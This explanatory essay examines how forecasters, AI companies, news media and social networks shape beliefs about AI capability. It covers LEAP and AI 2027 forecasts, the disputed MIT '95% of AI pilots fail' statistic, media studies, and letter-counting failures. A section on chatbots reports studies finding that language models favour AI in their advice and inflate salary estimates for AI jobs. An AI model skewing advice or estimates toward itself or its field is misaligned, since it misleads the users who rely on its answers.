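The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median forecast among 339 experts was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 50%. AI passed both figures about four years early, so both groups underestimated progress, but the experts were closer.

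The panel's forecasts for programming went out of date even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the 14% forecast was equivalent to about two. The experts were too cautious, but the percentages exaggerate their error because each problem is worth almost seven points.

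The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a spring 2026 survey, experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to all three year-end forecasts.

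Superforecasters no longer look like the most cautious group on every question. In the same survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Among people who had also answered in 2025, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts did, and the public's estimates barely changed. Todd's ranking of the groups therefore fits their forecasts from 2022 and 2025 better than their more recent ones.

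In reporting early LEAP results, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked experts to predict how panelists would describe progress in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of them to choose "rapid". This share is not a probability of rapid progress, because an expert could expect 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that the other 77% will be right. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute corrected its wording after readers objected.

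### How the most aggressive forecast has fared

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might surpass humans at everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who work with the AI Futures Project, considered 2027 the single most likely year for this but thought a later date more likely than not.

Ten months later, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later revised this to about 75%. A year of predicted progress takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%. By August 2026 their estimate was 70% to 90%.

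These percentages depend on how the authors combine very different measures. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, though faulty tests in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall.

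Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could fully automate coding was 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave November 2027 as Kokotajlo's median and January 2030 as Lifland's. The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

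The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the yearly gain on METR's combined test score rose from about 15 points to about 29, or 1.9 times as much. METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On that guess, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even under Kokotajlo's version of the group's forecasting model, the chance of that much acceleration by November 2026 had been below 4%.

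The group could have been too cautious, or METR's estimate could be too high. If the speedup were only 1.1 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be too small to surprise anyone. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the same report and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast their work was going.

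### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd's conclusion holds up well for difficult mathematics and programming, where forecasters of every kind underestimated how fast AI would improve. These are also subjects in which automatic checking makes training easier, as Karpathy pointed out. If one cause made AI improve quickly at all of them, the misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon are closer to a single mistake than to three independent ones.

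A different set of forecasts for 2025 was quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 81% |

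The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The largest error, on Cybench, may have been partly the organisers' fault. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that they told respondents the best score so far was 35%, when a US government institute had already recorded 45%. The respondents may have followed AI more closely than most people, but they expected FrontierMath scores to reach 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, writing in August that year, expected only 32% a year after that. His error was partly his own, since not every informed person made it.

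Experts forecast that 4% of work tasks would be done with AI, and the actual share was 5.7%, about 1.4 times the forecast. They were further off on the hard programming problems, where the result was more than twice their forecast and came a year early. In METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine learning experts expected AI to cut developers' working time by more than a third, but AI increased that time. In roughly the same period, experts underestimated what AI could do on tests and overestimated how much it would help skilled programmers with their own projects.

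Revenue is the main exception. Five months before the forecast period ended, sales had already exceeded the superforecasters' prediction by at least $10 billion. Customers pay for what they expect to gain from AI rather than for benchmark scores, but those expectations may be wrong.

### Predictions from the companies

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. The Navier–Stokes problem fits this rule. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. That meant July 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes that September. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, had said that AI was "very far away" from contributing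 anything serious to these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that LEAP panelists who expected fast progress often cited the DeepMind statement, while those who expected slow progress mostly ignored or dismissed it.

Other predictions are harder to score. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When the deadline passed, the figure for the software industry as a whole was still far from 90%. Amodei later said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic. Since he hadn't said whose code he meant, his critics and supporters could both claim to be right.

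Experts have predicted AI's effect on jobs less accurately than its abilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted his mistake, according to the conservative news site Townhall (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*). The advice would have been poor even if AI had matched radiologists at reading scans by 2021, because their job includes much more than that.

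It is too early to judge the boldest company predictions. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of the top AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. "Slightly too optimistic" therefore describes only their short-range predictions, and people whose benchmark forecasts are off by a few months could still be off by decades on superintelligence. The 2022 tournament gives some reason for caution, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views about long-term risks.

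### Why experts disagree about the same results

Much of the disagreement is about what a good test score leads to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity did. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, someone has to turn an AI model into a reliable product, and organisations then have to change their habits, rules and staff to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

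The best evidence for their view is that benchmark scores have risen enormously with little visible effect on employment or economic growth. The study of AI agents that Kapoor worked on also found that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. And when companies adopted AI coding tools, they wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software, because people still had to review the code.

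The AI Futures Project replies, in effect, that AI can become extremely powerful without spreading through the whole economy, as long as it speeds up the work of the few companies that build it. These companies can adopt their own tools almost at once and use them to build still better ones. METR's estimate is the strongest evidence for this so far, but it relies on a score made up mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. If they are right, researchers will be slowed by steps that these tests leave out, such as choosing what to study or waiting for large experiments to finish.

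The past two years make it hard to settle this dispute, because both sides expected roughly what happened to the economy. Their forecasts differ more for the next few years. If AI companies automate most of their research and progress doesn't speed up much, the case for rapid change will look considerably weaker. If progress keeps accelerating while hospitals and law firms change slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about adoption and wrong about how capable AI will become.

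LEAP's panelists also disagreed about what AI's gold medals at the mathematics olympiad meant. Some took them as a sign that AI would soon solve much harder problems. Others replied that talented teenagers solve olympiad problems in an afternoon using known methods, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for a career. The median expert put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem, or helping substantially, at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. The optimists seem to have been right about AI's ability. But some of the pessimists objected that the Clay Institute couldn't confirm a solution in time, because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Those panelists could have given a low probability without underestimating AI.

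Experts' forecasts seem to depend little on their field. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Most of the disagreement was between individuals in the same field. Many were also very unsure, and their own uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts.

Access to unreleased models probably matters more. Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as the public to expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and they may have seen results that outsiders hadn't. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and its report changed the minds of forecasters who had followed AI closely for years. Outsiders have to decide how much to trust an account they can't fully check. Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising because he had already trusted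 the companies' earlier statements, which the AI Futures Project had evidently trusted less.

Companies also have a reason to exaggerate, because high expectations help them raise money and hire people. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. A reader commenting on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that people should treat chief executives' predictions as weak evidence and pay more attention to outside experts and superforecasters. The advice was sensible, but following it would have made people's predictions about mathematics and programming less accurate.

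Sceptics have interests too. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy". A public critic has a reputation to protect, as does anyone who publishes a scenario such as *AI 2027*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes a report that superforecasters were "bullish" about AI overtaking them, and argues that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters and AI together. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it would lose business if customers decided AI could do the job alone.

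Asking people for probabilities reduces the influence of such interests, because exaggerated forecasts lower their scores. LEAP asks its panelists for probabilities, and Narayanan co-wrote its first paper. AI company leaders mostly make their predictions in interviews and essays, without a probability or an agreed test, so they can take credit for the ones that come true and reinterpret the rest.

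## How do news media shape beliefs about AI capability?

Through the news, people learn about AI systems they haven't used and studies they haven't read. A story can be misleading because its source was wrong or because the journalist left out something important. But it may not change what readers believe, so researchers need different kinds of evidence to establish what the news contains and how it affects them.

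### Optimism, caution and capability

Researchers study what the news contains through *content analysis*, in which people or computer programs sort many articles by fixed rules. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked specific hopes and fears.

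Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. The fear of losing control of AI became more than three times as common in AI articles as it had been in the 1980s, while complaints that AI was progressing too slowly became less common.

Only one of these measures, complaints about slow progress, directly concerns what AI can do. An article about killer drones could count as pessimistic and still convince readers that AI is highly capable. The ratings were also rough, since the workers agreed only 70% of the time on whether an article was optimistic or pessimistic.

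More recent coverage differs a lot between regions. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to identify the lesson of each of 8,924 articles about AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and September 2024 in 12 English-language outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles emphasized risk, greed and bias more, and progress and cooperation less, than articles from the other regions.

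The researchers then checked whether North American journalists were unusually negative about AI or about everything. They compared the AI articles with 4,000 others that had come up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI.

| Share of articles with a negative tone | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about AI | 33% | 13–15% |
| Not mainly about AI | 41% | 15–25% |

North American outlets were more negative than outlets elsewhere about both AI and other subjects, and they were less negative about AI than about the other subjects. Articles with a cautionary lesson were 15 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, because warnings about AI are likely to be negative in tone. The comparison in the table is better evidence that the caution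 reflects a general habit of North American news.

People in China also expect more from AI than Americans do, which fits the difference in coverage but doesn't show that the coverage caused the difference in beliefs. Journalists may write more positively where readers already like AI, and most people in China don't get their news from English-language outlets.

### Company announcements as news

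AI companies supply much of the news about their own products. Brennen and colleagues studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream UK outlets for the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). They found that more sources came from industry than from any other group, and articles often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The study came out four years before ChatGPT, so these proportions may have changed. Piper and Pearman didn't count sources, so their study can't show whether industry still supplies the most.

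Announcements can exaggerate AI's abilities even when they are all true. Suppose a company tries its system on 20 kinds of work and announces only the five that the system does well. Someone who reads all the resulting stories will see five successes and no failures. A journalist can't correct this selection effect by checking the five claims.

Still, a company's announcement is sometimes the best information available. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index came from Anthropic's announcement, and a reader who ignored it because Anthropic had an interest in the result would have had an outdated idea of what AI agents could do.

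Company leaders also make some of the most frightening claims about AI. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have for years alternated between warning that AI could exterminate humanity and that it could take people's jobs. Stories about these warnings can make readers like AI less but think it more capable.

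### How METR chose a title for its chart

Researchers also have to decide how to summarise their results for the public. METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed down experienced developers who believed it had made them faster. That August, METR explained how it had chosen the title of the study's main chart. It expected people to share the chart widely and thought many of them would look at nothing else in the study.

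METR considered the title "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence that developers overestimated the speedup from AI was stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, and the overestimate seemed more likely to apply to other developers. The alternative title, "AI Slows Down Developers", could lead people to conclude that AI tools weren't capable or useful in general.

METR nevertheless chose to put the slowdown in the title, because it had measured a real effect and thought the other wording understated it. Many of its researchers believed that AI was already impressive and improving fast. If they were wrong, playing down contrary evidence would have misled people. To limit misunderstanding, METR included the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of people and tasks in the title and subtitle. *Fortune* still treated the trial as evidence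 about workplaces in general.

METR had earlier reported that AI systems could complete longer and longer software tasks of the kind a computer can score. Many people thought the result applied to tasks of every kind, which makes AI look more capable than the evidence supports. Leaving out the conditions of the developer trial has the opposite effect, making AI look less useful.

Phrases can lose their original meaning in the same way. Lin's example is "stochastic parrots", a nickname for language models that began as shorthand for a broad critique. The critique covered the models' size, the origins of their training data and the harm that humanlike text could do, as well as the claim that models put words together without reference to their meaning. People now use the phrase as a complete description of language models, which can lead them to dismiss abilities that tests have measured.

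### How "95% of AI pilots fail" became a fact

One of the best-known statistics about AI comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. Fortune (2025) brought the report to wide attention that August, writing that about 5% of companies' AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Headlines elsewhere were blunter, including one from *Inc.* quoted in Raynovich's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025): "MIT Reveals That 95 Percent of AI Pilots Fail".

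The 95% failure figure concerns AI tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task. MIT NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached the pilot stage and 5% had put one into production. So 80% never ran a pilot, and among those that did, the success rate was 25%. Wiblin, who examined the report in 2026, objects that the headline counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures.

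Journalists weren't the only ones to confuse these groups. MIT NANDA used the same percentages for several different things.

| MIT NANDA's claim | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|
| 95% get zero return | Organisations |
| 5% extract millions in value | Pilots |
| 5% reach production | Custom AI tools |
| 95% fail | AI "solutions" for companies |

"Zero return" also doesn't follow from MIT NANDA's definition of success. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would have failed this test. But a tool could pass because an executive believed it had made staff more productive, and people are often wrong about that. The 5% therefore measures perception, and the true share could be lower or higher.

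The sample was also small. *Fortune* reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but according to Wiblin, the report describes 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* (Zava, 2026) adds that the researchers collected the responses at conferences. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. Three successes out of 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%, even if the researchers had chosen the organisations at random.

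Wiblin calls a 25% success rate impressive, but that rate comes from two or three successes among about ten organisations that ran pilots. With so small a sample, the true rate could easily be below 10% or above 50%. MIT NANDA called its own figures only "directionally accurate".

The headlines also left out the report's findings about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed one, and employees at over 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. MIT NANDA gave these tools less weight because it thought they mainly made individuals more productive without affecting profit. That may be a good reason for an investor to discount them, but the findings are highly relevant to whether AI can do useful work.

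Even a sympathetic account changed MIT NANDA's explanation for why AI pilots failed. Kahn (2025) wrote in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* that the main problem was a "learning gap", meaning that people and organisations didn't know how to use AI properly. MIT NANDA used the term mostly for a weakness of the tools, which didn't remember feedback, adapt to their context or improve over time. Kahn's readers could therefore conclude that the technology was fine.

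### Why the figure lasted

Kahn links the report to a fall in the shares of Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies that week, though Altman had also just said that some AI startups were in a bubble. Earlier surveys had reported similar failures without causing a fall in share prices. One by the consulting firm Capgemini in 2023 found that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. Kahn thinks investors were looking for a reason to sell. If so, they used the headline to justify doubts they already had, and the fall in share prices is poor evidence that the headline changed many minds.

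The MIT name probably helped the claim spread, as Wiblin argues. He also notes that the report wasn't publicly available when the *Fortune* story went viral. Readers had to request it through an online form, so most couldn't check the number.

MIT NANDA had an interest in its report's conclusion, because the report recommended AI agents that learn and remember and named NANDA among the frameworks that would support them. Wiblin found that all four authors worked on AI agents. Kahn saw no sign that they had skewed the results, and they may sincerely believe in what they are building. But the case shows that people who work in AI can have a reason to make existing AI look weak.

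Some of the report's critics have interests too. Raynovich's firm sells research on how companies use AI, including a database of more than 130 case studies in which companies described benefits. That many successes are compatible with thousands of failures that no company publicised, so he is wrong to argue that they make a 95% failure rate impossible. His stronger objection is that the report never explains where the 95% comes from. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and couldn't find out either.

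People kept repeating the figure despite these criticisms. In spring 2026 The New Republic wrote that 95% of corporate AI pilot programmes had received zero return, combining MIT NANDA's separate claims about organisations and pilots. Blake (2026) repeated the figure on 2 November in *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time*. By then it was badly out of date as well as unreliable, since Wiblin says the pilots had used models from 2024.

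The statistic is flawed, but its general conclusion may still be right. The New Republic also cites a February 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which 80% of companies actively using AI reported no effect on productivity. But neither figure measures AI's capability. A company may get no productivity gain from a capable system because its staff won't use it, and resistance to new tools was the most common obstacle in MIT NANDA's own survey.

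### Can a message change what people believe?

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether messages about AI affect beliefs. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch either no video or a video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. Everyone then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

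| Average rating on a seven-point scale | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so people weren't just repeating what they had heard.

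Thinking more highly of a model's mind didn't lead people to trust its answers more. Trust was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77. A viewer could come away thinking that language models reason well and have intentions but are less dependable as a source of facts. A survey that measured only trust, or only opinions of the model's mind, would miss part of the video's effect.

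Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a practical test. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of AI's mental capacities, but it hardly affected how much participants relied on Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video, differences small enough to be due to chance.

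The machine video did make people more careful when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. Those who had watched it agreed with Theta's answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. This caution is useful because a contradiction is a good reason to doubt an answer.

Chen and colleagues tested only the immediate effect of a single video, so real news coverage may have a larger or smaller influence. People see many stories over several years, often with conflicting messages, and they can ignore any of them. Lin cites research finding that humanlike descriptions of AI have become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies them, so some readers repeatedly see messages like those in the companion video.

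These studies don't show whether news coverage has a lasting influence on beliefs. Content analyses don't measure readers' beliefs, and the experiments ended within minutes of the message. US adults' expectations of a Nobel-level discovery by AI rose between August and September 2026, but two polls can't show whether news coverage was the reason. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly how often they think AI would succeed at particular tasks, and record the news they saw between surveys. Randomly giving some of them extra news stories for several months would help separate the effect of the news from people's choice of what to read.

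First-hand experience may weaken whatever effect the news has, as it weakened the effect of false descriptions in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. News probably matters most for systems that people can't easily try, such as AI agents that do scientific research.

### The AI effect

People who hear about a new AI ability and believe the story may still not change their opinion of AI's intelligence. One reason is the *AI effect*: people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess, the classic example, seemed to require deep thought until the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many people then decided that the machine was only calculating.

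Fast and Horvitz found that the subjects most closely associated with AI in the *New York Times* changed over time. They included chess in the late 1990s, search engines in the late 2000s and driverless vehicles after 2010. The AI effect, in which people stop thinking of familiar technology as AI, could help explain this. But newspapers also prefer new subjects, and chess programs were no longer news by 2010.

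Abandoning an old test is sometimes reasonable. Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation or drive a car, so its victory was poor evidence of broader intelligence. But it would be wrong to conclude that Deep Blue wasn't good at chess.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), Santoro and Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated traits that AI seems to lack, such as morality, as more essential to being human than other participants did. These readers could have changed their views about what is essential to being human while fully accepting what AI can do.

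The AI effect makes vague survey questions hard to interpret. If people raise their standard for "intelligence" as fast as AI improves, the share who call AI intelligent will stay the same while its measured capability rises. In Chen and colleagues' studies, the average rating of the AI cognitive capacities included in both surveys fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between November 2024 and August 2025, though AI models improved a great deal in those nine months. People may have raised their standards, or more experience with AI may have shown them its limits. Slight differences in how the researchers recruited the two groups may also have contributed. Asking whether AI can do a specific task, such as booking a trip within a given budget, would avoid the problem because the standard stays fixed.

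### Chatbots' optimism about AI

People can also ask chatbots about AI's prospects, and the answers tend to be favourable. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. The 100 prompts didn't mention AI, but the models included it in 75% of their top-five lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about studies and startups, compared with 41% of those about investments.

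These recommendations aren't necessarily biased, since AI might be an excellent field to enter and nobody knows how often a good adviser would suggest it. For a test with checkable answers, the researchers also had the models estimate salaries for 2,004 US jobs, half of them in AI, and compared the estimates with official wage records. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for similar jobs outside AI.

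In a further test, the researchers changed only the job title and kept details such as location and industry the same. An AI title typically raised a model's salary estimate by 10.2%, while recorded salaries were 2.7% higher for AI jobs than for the matched jobs.

A general tendency towards optimism could explain part of the salary results. *OptimismBench* (2026) found that 14 of 16 models leaned towards optimism when they had to estimate a probability themselves, and that the bias disappeared when the question stated the probability. The two exceptions, both Anthropic models, leaned towards pessimism. General optimism can't fully explain the salary results, though, because it should raise estimates for other jobs as much as for AI jobs.

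Trabelsi and colleagues tested the models' answers but didn't measure what users came to believe after reading them. A chatbot could also overestimate what AI jobs pay and still underestimate what AI can do, especially if it can't search the web and its training data describe systems that are a year or two old.

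## How do social networks change what people believe AI can do?

Social networks such as X and Reddit promote posts that attract attention. People rarely post about AI doing routine tasks correctly, such as converting ounces to grams, and the posts that spread tend to show funny mistakes or astonishing successes. People who judge AI by what they see there are therefore judging it by unusual cases.

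### A million mistakes to choose from

Suppose a billion people each ask a chatbot one question, and 0.1% of the answers are absurd. That gives people a million absurd answers to post. If the developers make such answers ten times rarer, 100,000 remain, still far more than anyone could read. Someone who sees five funny mistakes a week could keep seeing five a week and never learn that the chatbot had improved.

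What people post depends on how likely they are to share each kind of answer, as well as on how common it is:

share of posts showing absurd answers = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose AI systems give a billion answers, and one million of them are absurd. If people post 1% of the absurd answers and 0.001% of the rest, they post 10,000 absurd answers and 9,990 others. About half of the posts then show an absurd answer, although only 0.1% of all the answers are absurd.

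After the tenfold improvement, the share of posts showing absurd answers falls to 9%, so a person who read every post would notice the change. But people see only a few posts, mostly ones that others have already liked. Mistakes may also become more fun to share as they become rarer. If people post 10% of absurd answers instead of 1%, the share returns to half.

Impressive demonstrations shared on social networks can mislead people about how reliable an AI system is. Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance of building a working video game from a single instruction, and 100 people each try it once. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If one person succeeds and posts a video while the others post nothing, viewers can't tell from the video whether the agent succeeds 2% or 90% of the time.

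The video still proves that the agent can sometimes build a game, which is new information for anyone who thought it impossible. For some kinds of work, such as proving a theorem, one success is enough, because a correct proof stays correct however many earlier attempts failed. But someone who wants an agent to do their bookkeeping every week needs to know how often it fails.

### Posts, posters and readers

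*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) used keywords to collect Reddit posts about generative AI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. The number of posts rose gradually, with sharp peaks around major announcements such as the release of GPT-4. It was highest in April and May 2025, when Llama 4 and Claude 4 came out. If people post most about AI when a model is new, their posts will contain many first impressions and fewer opinions based on months of use.

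On social networks, a small number of people can decide what many more discuss. *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) analyzed Reddit discussions found by searching for 15 phrases, such as "AI tutors in schools", and removing irrelevant posts by hand. This left 1,199 posts by 781 people and 13,959 comments by 12,598 people, or about 16 commenters for every person who started a discussion. The paper treats these numbers as a sign of diverse voices, but people who read the discussions without commenting are not in the data, and they may have had different opinions.

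*Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) covers both forums where visual artists discuss AI and forums for users of particular tools, such as the image generator Midjourney. People who join a Midjourney forum probably think more highly of the tool than artists who avoid AI do, so a study that used only one kind of forum could easily misrepresent what artists in general think.

All three studies describe what people wrote, which is weak evidence of what readers believe. Someone may share a chatbot's mistake because it's funny and still rely on the chatbot every day, and readers may laugh at the mistake without thinking less of the chatbot.

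A post's view count doesn't show how many people came to think AI was more capable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that a warning that AI could end humanity, by someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, drew 142 million views on X. A view means that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. The warning did have political influence, as it prompted members of Congress to call for new regulations. The experiment with videos about language models gave better evidence of belief because researchers questioned the viewers afterwards.

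### The letters in "strawberry"

For a while, a popular way to make a chatbot look stupid was to ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". Most models answered two instead of three. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that software converts text into *tokens*, numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, so language models don't receive separate letters. GPT-4 got the answer right when users asked it to list the letters first and then count the r's.

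Tokens don't fully explain these mistakes. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that models could recognise which letters a word contained but had trouble counting them, and that most failed when a letter appeared more than twice. "Strawberry", with its three r's, was therefore especially hard. Someone who asked about the p's in "apple" would have been more likely to get a correct answer, and would have had little reason to post it.

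People who concluded from the joke that models were bad with letters were right. On *CharBench* (2025), a test of four tasks involving the letters in words, models averaged 50.3% and the best, GPT-4o, scored 70.7%. Counting a letter was the easiest of the four, and finding its position was harder. But people could learn very little from the joke about whether the same models could summarise a contract.

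OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024 and code-named "Strawberry", correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" after about 22 seconds of reasoning. By November 2025 the leading models all got it right, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but small changes, such as adding an extra r to the word, could still cause mistakes. The paper also gives evidence that developers trained recent models on the question. If they did, a correct answer is poor evidence that a model can count letters in general. The researchers were trying to trip the models up, so the failures they found are a poor guide to how often models make mistakes.

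*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates for eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Without a reasoning step, the models correctly counted the characters in 97.7% of English words that formed a single token but only 46.2% of those split into six or more. With reasoning, the figures were 100% and 75%. The models could almost always identify whether a word contained a given letter, but the best of them scored only 6.75% at copying the text between two numbered positions in a long document.

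These models are much smaller than the best ones, so the results don't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can count letters. Models scored 98% on the mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, which suggests that such mistakes are now uncommon in strong models. However, Kelly and colleagues found that reading text in images remains one of the models' weaker areas.

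### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all said to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post received 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

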